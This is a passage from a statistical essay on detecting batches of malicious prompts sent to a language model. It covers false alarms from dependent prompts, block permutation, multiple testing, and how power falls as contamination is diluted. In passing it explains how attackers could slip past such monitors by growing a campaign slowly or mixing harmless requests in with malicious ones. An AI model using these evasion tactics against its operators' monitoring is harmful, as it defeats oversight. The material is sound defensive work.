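A rolling reference is especially vulnerable to slow attacks. When Khilar simulated a campaign that grew gradually during the eight calibration weeks, every detector's detection rate fell sharply, to nearly zero for two of them. An operator could also keep an older, human-reviewed reference and compare new traffic with both. A change of 0.02 standard deviations per week is hard to detect from one week to the next, but after ten weeks it adds up to 0.2, which is more than six standard errors for a batch of 1,000. Harmless drift would set off the same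 alarm, so someone would have to investigate the cause.

### Prompts that depend on one another

Benign prompts often come in groups, for example when one user rephrases a question five times or a class of students works on the same homework. If scores within a group are alike, the batch contains less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

Suppose that in the six-score example from the beginning, every user sends two prompts with identical scores. The batch contains one benign user's prompts, and the reference contains those of two other benign users. One time in three, the user in the batch has the highest scores. Only one of the 15 ways to choose two scores from six then gives such a high average, so p = 1/15, or about 0.067. A valid test would produce a p-value that low at most 6.7% of the time, but shuffling individual prompts does so 33% of the time. Shuffling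 whole users instead allows only three arrangements, so p is 1/3, which matches how often the user in the batch has the highest scores.

For larger batches, let m be the number of prompts in each group and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same group. The variance of the batch average is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent prompts. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 1,000 prompts are worth about 270 independent ones. The true standard error is 1.92 times what the test assumes. With a very large reference, a threshold of 2.33 assumed standard errors is only 1.21 true ones, and the test flags about 11% of clean batches instead of 1%. Adding more groups of the same kind doesn't help, because the factor stays the same.

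The problem is worst when all the prompts in a batch come from one user. With the same correlation of 0.3 and 100 prompts, a test at the 1% level would flag roughly a third of benign users. Most people's prompts differ a little from the average user's, and a large sample makes that difference statistically significant.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found similar error rates in surveys with a language model playing the consumers. They wrote 50 versions of one message about buying sneakers and repeatedly compared two sets of these versions as if they were different messages. Simulated shoppers said whether they would be interested in buying the sneakers, and a sign test compared how many favoured each set. Any preference the test found was a false alarm, because both sets carried the same message.

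With 50 shoppers, the sign test at the 5% level rejected in 31% to 72% of runs for nine of the ten models. The tenth model always answered yes. In some settings, the rates for the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each preference, exceeded 80%. If one set happens to contain more appealing wording, it tends to appeal to all the shoppers, so their answers are not independent. Adding shoppers made the problem worse because the test treats each answer as independent evidence.

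Helm and Priebe also try to prove that the sign test's false positive rate exceeds its level whenever wording affects different shoppers in the same direction, but the proof doesn't work as stated. In its model, a change of wording shifts the answers to both messages equally, so the shift cancels when the test subtracts one from the other. The theorem also covers two shoppers, where an ordinary sign test can never reject at the 5% level. In the experiment, the two sets contained different wordings, so the shifts didn't cancel. The measured rates are therefore better evidence than the proof, which also doesn't cover the Wilcoxon test.

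### Shuffling blocks instead of prompts

A block permutation test accounts for dependence by shuffling whole groups. Helm and Priebe average over all the shoppers for each pair of wordings, then randomly swap the two messages within each pair. Their test's measured false positive rate at the 5% level was between 1% and 8% for the nine models.

Their published procedure can't fully explain these results. Five pairs allow only 32 patterns of swaps, and every pattern has a mirror image with an equally large difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. A test at the 5% level should therefore never reject, but they report a power of up to 67% with five wordings per message. The experiments may have used a different reshuffle, or used very few reshuffles and left out the "+1".

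Block permutation has two costs:

- It reduces power. For 1,000 prompts in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3, the shift needed for 80% power at the 1% level rises from 0.10 to 0.19 standard deviations. The lower figure was never real, since it came from a test with too many false alarms.
- It raises the smallest possible p-value, because there are fewer blocks than prompts. A batch from one user counts as one block, so the operator needs at least 99 reference users to reach a p-value of 1%, however many prompts each of them sent.

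The blocks must also be exchangeable. The average score varies less for a user with 100 prompts than for a user with two, so the operator should compare users who sent similar numbers of prompts.

The right block to resample may be larger than a user. Khilar tried to simulate clean weeks by resampling individual accounts, but this failed because it removed the coordination among ordinary users, which resampling whole weeks preserved. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarm in 960 test windows, which would put its false positive rate below about 0.3% if the windows were independent. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and if weeks are the independent unit, the data are consistent with a rate of up to about 12%.

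### Choosing the score on the test data

A test on hidden states requires a choice of layer, and a kernel test requires a kernel and a bandwidth. An operator who tries several options and reports the smallest p-value raises the false positive rate. If the tests on a model's 32 layers were independent, at least one would reach the 1% level on 28% of clean batches. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 1%.

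The two remedies for overfitting in the classifier two-sample test also work for choosing a layer. The first is to choose the layer on one half of the batch and test on the other, which would cut power at the 1% level from 80% to about 47% if the reference is large. The second is to repeat the choice for every reshuffle, with the largest result across all 32 layers as the statistic. This uses all the data but loses some power if many layers are uninformative, because they raise the threshold without helping detection.

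The simplest option is to make every choice using earlier data. To bound how much of a benchmark is contaminated, Shihab and colleagues use one part of their data to train the score, another to estimate how well it works, and a third for the test itself. They warn that tuning the score on the third part invalidates the bound's guarantee.

The same problem affects published results. If researchers choose the layer or threshold that looks best on their benchmark, its detection rate and false positive rate will both tend to look better than they are. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments, and 74 of them were wrong. The monitor was then evaluated once, on 17 later weeks not used in its design, and its false positive rate was about 2% at a nominal 1%.

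### Ten thousand batches a day

A test whose false positive rate exactly matches its nominal level can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator tests 10,000 batches a day at the 1% level with 80% power, and 10 of the batches are contaminated. The test flags 8 of the contaminated batches and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 13 is real.

A stricter significance level removes most false alarms but also many detections. The table's values are based on the assumption that the test statistic follows a bell curve with the same spread for clean and contaminated batches.

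| Rule | False alarms per day | Contaminated batches flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% level | 100 | 8 |
| 0.01% level | 1 | 2.9 |
| 0.0001% level | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 1% level, then a second test at 1% on new prompts from the same source | 1 | 6.4 |

The 0.0001% level comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 1% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a day at or below 1%, which is stricter than most operators need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, but even when set to allow 10% of alarms to be false on average, it flags a single batch out of 10,000 only if that batch's p-value is 0.001% or less.

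Testing flagged sources again works much better in this example and needs extra data for only about 1% of the sources. However, it delays the response and removes only false alarms due to chance. A benign user whose prompts are consistently unusual would be flagged both times. The operator could instead use batches about twice as large, which would restore the power to 80% at the 0.01% level.

Some details that hardly matter at the 5% level also matter more at strict levels. A permutation test needs at least 9,999 reshuffles to reach a p-value of 0.01%. If the operator uses 1,000 and leaves out the "+1", about 10 of the 10,000 clean batches each day will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for repeated testing can remove those. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* calls this combination the most worrying consequence of leaving out the "+1".

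Sharing one reference sample among all the batches causes the same problem as sharing a calibration set. Suppose the reference sample is the same size as each batch. The false positive rate averages 1% over all the reference samples the operator might have drawn, but for one sample in 20 it is 5% or more. An operator with such a sample would get at least 500 false alarms a day until someone replaced it. If the reference sample is ten times as large as a batch, the rate is 2.7% or more for one sample in 20.

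Finally, the operator could run fewer tests. A single weekly test of all the traffic at the 1% level would raise a false alarm about once every two years. But the malicious prompts would then be a much smaller share of the batch.

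## How power falls with the contaminated fraction

A test that compares average scores loses power quickly as malicious prompts become a smaller share of the batch. When that share falls from 10% to 1%, the test needs about 100 times as many prompts to detect them as often. Tests that use only the most extreme scores can have much more power, but only if each malicious prompt scores well outside the usual range.

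Let P be the distribution of benign scores, C the distribution of malicious scores and π the contaminated fraction. If each prompt is malicious with probability π, independently of the others, the batch scores follow the mixture

Q = (1 − π)P + πC.

The average of any function of the score differs between Q and P by π times as much as it does between C and P. If malicious prompts score δ higher than benign ones on average, the batch average rises by πδ. MMD, the kernel-based distance between distributions, is the largest such difference among the functions a kernel allows. The MMD between the reference and the batch is therefore π times the MMD between benign and malicious prompts, and its square scales with π².

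For a batch of m prompts, sampling noise is proportional to 1/√m in a batch average and to 1/m in the estimate of the squared MMD, if the reference is the same size as the batch. In both cases, m has to grow roughly as 1/π² to maintain power as the contaminated fraction π falls. A test that learns its kernel or classifier from the batch may lose even more power, because it also has to learn the difference from diluted data.

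### Power of a test on averages

Suppose benign scores have a standard deviation of 1, malicious scores have the same spread, and the reference is so large that its own error is negligible. A one-sided test at the 1% level flags the batch if its average exceeds the benign average by more than 2.33/√m. The mixture has a variance of 1 + π(1 − π)δ², so the power is approximately

Φ( (πδ√m − 2.33) / √(1 + π(1 − π)δ²) ),

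where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting this to 80% gives the required batch size:

m ≈ [ (2.33 + 0.84 √(1 + π(1 − π)δ²)) / (πδ) ]².

For small π, this is close to 10/(πδ)². The table shows the results for a shift of one standard deviation.

| Contaminated fraction | Power with 100 prompts | Power with 1,000 | Power with 10,000 | Prompts needed for 80% power |
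|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | ~100% | ~100% | 43 |
| 20% | 38% | ~100% | ~100% | 260 |
| 10% | 10% | 79% | ~100% | 1,030 |
| 5% | 4% | 23% | 99.5% | 4,060 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9% | 100,600 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the required batch size. At 50% contamination, Welch's test needs a little over 50 prompts instead of 43, because it uses the batch's own spread, which the malicious prompts widen. CodeSIFT's AUROC also depended strongly on the contaminated fraction.

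If the batch contains k malicious prompts, then πδ√m equals kδ/√m, so adding benign prompts lowers power. With a shift of one standard deviation, the test detects 100 malicious prompts 79% of the time when they are mixed with 900 benign ones, but only 9% when they are mixed with 9,900. An attacker can therefore reduce the chance of detection by sending harmless requests alongside the malicious ones.

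The operator can also exploit this by choosing batches in which an attack would be concentrated. Suppose 100 accounts send 10 prompts each, and all 10 from one account are malicious. A test on the whole batch has about 2% power. Testing each account separately at the 0.01% level keeps the overall false positive rate at about 1% and catches the malicious account 29% of the time. This calculation ignores ordinary differences between users, which would cause extra false alarms.

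### The limit set by the reference

With m prompts in the batch and n in the reference, the standard error of the difference in averages is √(1/m + 1/n), which never falls below 1/√n. With 1,000 reference prompts, 10% contamination and a shift of one standard deviation, the power is 46% for a batch of 1,000 prompts, 75% for 10,000, and just under 80% for an unlimited number. At 1% contamination, reaching 80% power would take more than 100,000 reference prompts, however large the batch.

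A test that needs M prompts with an unlimited reference set needs about Mn/(n − M) when the reference set has n prompts. If M is n or more, no batch is large enough. Shihab and colleagues applied this formula to five scores for detecting whether a small language model had trained on a set of texts. They assumed that the model had seen 20% of the texts and aimed for 80% power at the 5% level. One score needed 837 texts with a reference set of 250, compared with 193 with an unlimited one. For two other scores, no number of texts would have been enough with the 250 reference texts. Drift in benign traffic also limits power, and a larger reference set from the same period doesn't remove that limit.

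### Counting extreme scores

Suppose 1% of a batch of 1,000 prompts is malicious and scores four standard deviations above the benign mean. The batch average rises by 0.04 standard deviations, and a test on averages at the 1% significance level detects the contamination about 16% of the time.

Another test counts the scores more than three standard deviations above the benign mean. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a clean batch has 1.35 such scores on average, and six or more only 0.3% of the time. The contaminated batch has almost 10 on average, because about 84% of the malicious prompts score that high. If the test flags batches with six or more, it detects the contaminated batch 92% of the time.

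The same rule does badly when the attack is weak and common. If 10% of the prompts are malicious and their scores are shifted by one standard deviation, the rule detects the contamination only 14% of the time, compared with 79% for the test on averages. Counting scores above 1 instead of 3 would raise the rule's detection rate to about 72%. The best cutoff therefore depends on the strength and frequency of an attack that the operator hasn't seen.

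Tail counts also require more data on benign traffic, because the operator has to know how often benign prompts score above 3, and a reference set of 1,000 contains only one or two that do. In the first example, an exact test at the 1% level that compares the batch's count with the count in such a set has a power of about 48%, down from 92%. With 10,000 reference prompts, the power is about 90%.

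### Higher criticism

Higher criticism tries many cutoffs instead of relying on one. The statistician John Tukey, who named it, told his students about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring how many standard errors the number of significant results is above the number expected by chance.

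Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, took the largest such excess over a range of levels. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value in a batch of m prompts, the statistic is

HC = max over i of (i − m p₍ᵢ₎) / √(m p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where i usually runs up to half the batch. For example, suppose 60 of 1,000 prompts have p-values of at most 0.05, while chance would produce 50. That excess is 1.5 standard errors. If the seventh-smallest p-value is 0.00135, where chance would produce 1.35 prompts, the excess there is 4.9 standard errors. HC is then at least 4.9, although the excess at the 5% level is unremarkable.

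In a clean batch, the smallest p-value can be tiny by chance and produce a huge excess, so this form of HC needs a high threshold. The distribution that Donoho and Jin give for the smallest p-value's excess implies a threshold of at least 9.9 for a 1% test, which the batch in the example would not reach. They recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/m. Their approximation puts its 1% threshold at about 4.2 for 1,000 prompts, and the batch would exceed that. An operator can check the threshold by simulating clean batches.

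Like higher criticism, the Berk–Jones statistic measures the excess of small p-values, but it does so differently. Donoho and Jin prefer higher criticism, whereas *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) says that Berk–Jones appears to work better in finite samples. Conformal p-values limit both methods because they can't be very small when the calibration set is small.

### The sparse detection boundary

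Donoho and Jin studied how rare and weak contamination can be before no test detects it. They set

π = m^(−β) and δ = √(2r log m),

where β measures rarity, r measures strength and log is the natural logarithm. When β is above ½, the batch has fewer than √m malicious prompts, too few to shift the average noticeably for the values of δ they consider. They credit the boundary to earlier work by Ingster, including *Some problems of hypothesis testing leading to infinitely divisible distributions* (1998). Detection becomes certain as m grows if r is above

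- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

Below this boundary, every test does no better than guessing in the limit. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary and does not require β or r as inputs. A test on the single highest score does equally well only when β is at least ¾ (at most about 10 malicious prompts in a batch of 10,000). Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails throughout this range if δ is at most √(2 log m).

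The best cutoff for detecting an excess of high scores can be well above the typical malicious score. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted up by about 2.04 standard deviations. This shift raises the batch average by 2.0 standard errors. The expected excess of scores above 2.04 is 3.4 standard errors, and the excess above 4.08, twice the shift, is 4.4. Raising the cutoff to 4.08 excludes most of the malicious scores that exceed 2.04, but an even larger share of the benign ones. For weak attacks (r below ¼), Donoho and Jin show that twice the shift is the best cutoff in the limit.

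The boundary is a poor guide to the shift needed at realistic batch sizes. For 10 malicious prompts among 10,000, it is at about 2.1 standard deviations, but a test that counts scores above 4 needs a shift of about 3.7 to reach 80% power at the 1% level. Donoho and Jin warn that the samples required near the boundary "can become enormous". In one of their examples, the expected excess of scores above the theoretically best cutoff is 1.6 standard errors with a million observations and 2.3 with ten billion. Chance alone produces an excess of roughly 2.5.

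### When averages do better

*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) shows that the t-test is asymptotically optimal when the number of contaminated items is well above √m and scores follow a bell curve. It calls the t-test "grossly suboptimal" when that number is well below √m. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) finds a similar division in regression problems, where higher criticism works across the whole sparse range.

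Higher criticism also reaches the boundary in the dense range, but searching over cutoffs reduces its power. *Detectability of nonparametric signals* (2017) shows that it has no asymptotic power exactly on the dense boundary, where an ideal test still has some. Power is also lost at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 prompts, 10% of them malicious and shifted by one standard deviation, the expected excess above a cutoff of 1 is about three standard errors, which is below the threshold of 4.2. Higher criticism would therefore usually miss a batch that the test on averages detects 79% of the time.

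An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect can run both a test on averages and a tail count, each at the 0.5% level. In the two examples with 1,000 prompts, the test on averages then detects the common, weak attack 71% of the time instead of 79%. The tail count still detects the rare, strong attack 92% of the time, because its false positive rate was already 0.3%.

Tail tests have another advantage if malicious scores vary more than benign ones. According to *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012), reliable detection of sparse contamination is then possible even without a growing shift in the average. For bell-shaped scores with no shift, detection requires the malicious variance to be more than twice the benign variance. A tail test could therefore catch an attacker who balances high scores with low ones.

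Human editing dilutes a language model's watermark by mixing in tokens without the hidden pattern, so edited text is a mixture like a contaminated batch of prompts. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) proves that tests which add up evidence over all tokens generally cannot reach the best possible detection boundary. A truncated goodness-of-fit test, which looks for the part of the distribution that departs most clearly from unmarked text, reaches it without knowing the watermarked share. However, a watermark's developer knows exactly how unmarked tokens should score, while an operator has to estimate this for benign prompts.

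Arias-Castro and Wang's tests avoid that problem because they require only that clean data be symmetric around zero. An operator can create this symmetry by pairing each incoming prompt with a random reference prompt and subtracting the reference score, because swapping two exchangeable scores changes only the sign of the difference. Their tail-run test sorts the differences by absolute value, largest first, and counts the positive ones before the first negative. In clean data each sign is like a fair coin toss, so a run of at least seven has a probability of 1/128, or about 0.8%.

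The false positive rate is exact for independent pairs, but one large negative difference ends the run. With 10 malicious prompts in 1,000, shifted by four standard deviations, about two benign pairs would have differences below −4. The test would usually miss the malicious prompts in this case, although a tail count usually detects them if the benign distribution is known accurately.

### Varying the affected share in practice

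In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how the detection of changes in image data depends on the share of images affected. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images in sets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with changes that included random noise, rotation and adversarial attacks. One method ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on each output of an image classifier and corrected for the number of tests. Another applied MMD to a compressed version of the images. The table gives the share of changes that each method detected at the 5% level.

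| Share of images affected | Separate tests, 50 images | Separate tests, 1,000 | Separate tests, 10,000 | MMD, 50 images | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 54% | 66% | 21% | 44% |
| 50% | 52% | 72% | 85% | 41% | 60% |
| 100% | 61% | 84% | 86% | 44% | 78% |

When every image was affected, the separate tests detected 61% of changes with 50 images. When only 10% of images were affected, they needed between 1,000 and 10,000 images to match that rate, or 20 to 200 times as many. The predicted factor of 100 is within that range, but the agreement is only rough. The figures average over changes of very different strength. With 10,000 images, the separate tests detected the strongest noise every time and the weakest only 10% of the time. One change removed images of one class instead of altering images, so it fits the mixture model less neatly.

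Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might work better when 10% of the images are affected. The theory supports this if each affected image is extreme on its own. It also suggests that their choice of test contributed to the result. Arias-Castro and Wang point out that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is noisiest near the median, which can hide a small excess in the tail.

A classifier trained to separate the two sets did particularly badly with 100 images or fewer, but caught up as the samples grew. Averaged over all the changes and shares of altered images, it detected a difference 3% of the time with 20 images and 51% of the time with 1,000. It trained on only half of each set, so its training data contained very few altered images when the sample was small and only a small share of it was altered.

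### What no test can detect

Shihab and colleagues apply the mixture model to benchmark contamination, where π is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model saw in training. They point out that no guarantee can depend on π and m alone, because seen questions might leave no trace in the model's behaviour. They therefore introduce a measure of separability, ρ. Its square is the average over clean scores of (c/p − 1)², where c/p is how many times more common a score is among contaminated items than among clean ones. For every test at level α, they prove that

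power ≤ α + ½ √((1 + π²ρ²)^m − 1).

For normally distributed scores with equal spread, ρ² equals e^(δ²) − 1, which is about 1.72 for a shift of one standard deviation. At 1% contamination, no test at the 1% level can have more than 23% power with 1,000 prompts, and none can reach 80% with fewer than about 7,300. These limits are loose, since a large-sample approximation gives about 58,000 prompts for even the best possible test, compared with 100,600 for a test on averages.

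For a shift of four standard deviations, ρ is nearly 3,000 and the bound rules out nothing at 1% contamination. A better choice of score helps in this case. Shihab and colleagues measure each score by its efficacy, the shift it produces divided by its standard deviation on clean data. Efficacy can never exceed ρ. The raw score in this example has an efficacy of 4. Replacing every score above 3 with 1 and the rest with 0 raises the efficacy to about 23.

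### Planning the size of a batch

The count test needs about 570 prompts for 80% power, far fewer than the 6,500 that a test on averages needs. But this is three times the 190 that the usual sample-size formula gives for that efficacy of 23. A batch of 190 contains about two malicious prompts on average, and the count test detects such a batch only 29% of the time. The formula gives too small a number because it assumes that the test statistic follows a bell curve, which a count of rare events in a small batch doesn't.

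Shihab and colleagues found the same kind of failure in real models. They continued training small language models on half of a text collection, then tried to detect mixtures in which 20% of the texts came from that half. Nine combinations of model and collection passed their validity checks. At the batch size that the formula gave for 80% power, the actual power was between 1% and 74%. Efficacy changed little between the planning data and the test data, so they suspect that the bell-curve approximation and a conservative test caused the shortfall, though they didn't isolate the cause.

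They then replaced the formula with a simulation:

1. Take scores from known clean and known seen texts, and mix them in the chosen proportion.
2. Run the actual permutation test on many such mixtures at each batch size.
3. Choose the smallest size at which a cautious estimate of the power reaches 80%.
4. Confirm that size, or increase it, using scores that played no part in choosing it.

The resulting sample sizes gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the simulation never reached 80% power, so it produced no sample size. The formula produced a sample size of 22 texts, which gave 1% power.

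An operator could use the same procedure for prompts, but would need independent items and clean controls that match the traffic, both of which are difficult to obtain. The score distributions of clean and contaminated items must also stay the same as π changes. This may be easier to satisfy for prompts than for benchmarks, because training on some questions can change a model's answers to others, whereas one user's prompt normally does not affect the answer to another's. But an attacker who sends fewer malicious prompts may also disguise each one more carefully.

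The biggest difference is in how the examples of contamination that the procedure needs are obtained. Shihab and colleagues could create them by training a model on chosen texts. An operator can only write or collect attacks, and the estimated power then applies to attacks that affect the score at least as strongly as those examples. In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, training on exact copies of benchmark questions shifted the model's loss by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and questions with shuffled words by 0.44. A shift of 0.44 instead of 1.01 would require about five times as many items. A test planned around obvious attacks could similarly use far too few prompts to detect disguised ones.

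### Reading a batch that passes

If a test doesn't flag a batch, the operator should report the smallest contaminated fraction that it would probably have found. For a test on averages with an unlimited reference, a 1% level and 80% power, this is roughly 3.2/(δ√m):

| Shift from malicious prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 64% | 20% | 6.3% |
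| 1 standard deviation | 33% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 2 standard deviations | 17% | 5% | 1.6% |

With 1,000 reference prompts, the 10% in the middle of the table rises to about 14%. The detectable fraction also depends on the test. If the benign distribution is known, then for 1,000 prompts and a shift of four standard deviations, the fraction is 2.6% for a test on averages and 0.8% for a test that counts scores above 3.

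A useful report might read: "The test did not flag this batch of 1,000 prompts. If malicious prompts raise the score by at least one standard deviation, it had an 80% chance of detecting contamination of 10% or more." With a shift of one standard deviation and 10% contamination, the test would still miss one contaminated batch in five. The report should also include the source of the assumed shift and whether the test kept its intended false positive rate on earlier clean batches.

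After scoring a batch, the operator can calculate an upper limit on the fraction of malicious traffic. The smallest detectable fraction can't serve as this limit because it is calculated without the batch's scores. Suppose the average score of 1,000 prompts is 0.02 standard deviations above the benign mean. The upper 95% confidence limit for the true difference is then 0.02 + 1.645/√1,000, or about 0.07. If malicious prompts raise the score by at least one standard deviation, at most about 7% of the traffic the batch came from is malicious, with 95% confidence. If they might raise it by only half a standard deviation, the limit doubles to about 14%.

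Shihab and colleagues' distribution-free lower bound on the contaminated fraction was zero in every trial with 512 items, even when contamination was present, so an operator can conclude very little from a bound of zero. They estimate that showing contamination at fractions of 10% to 20% would take 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group, depending on the fraction and on how well the score separates contaminated items from clean ones.
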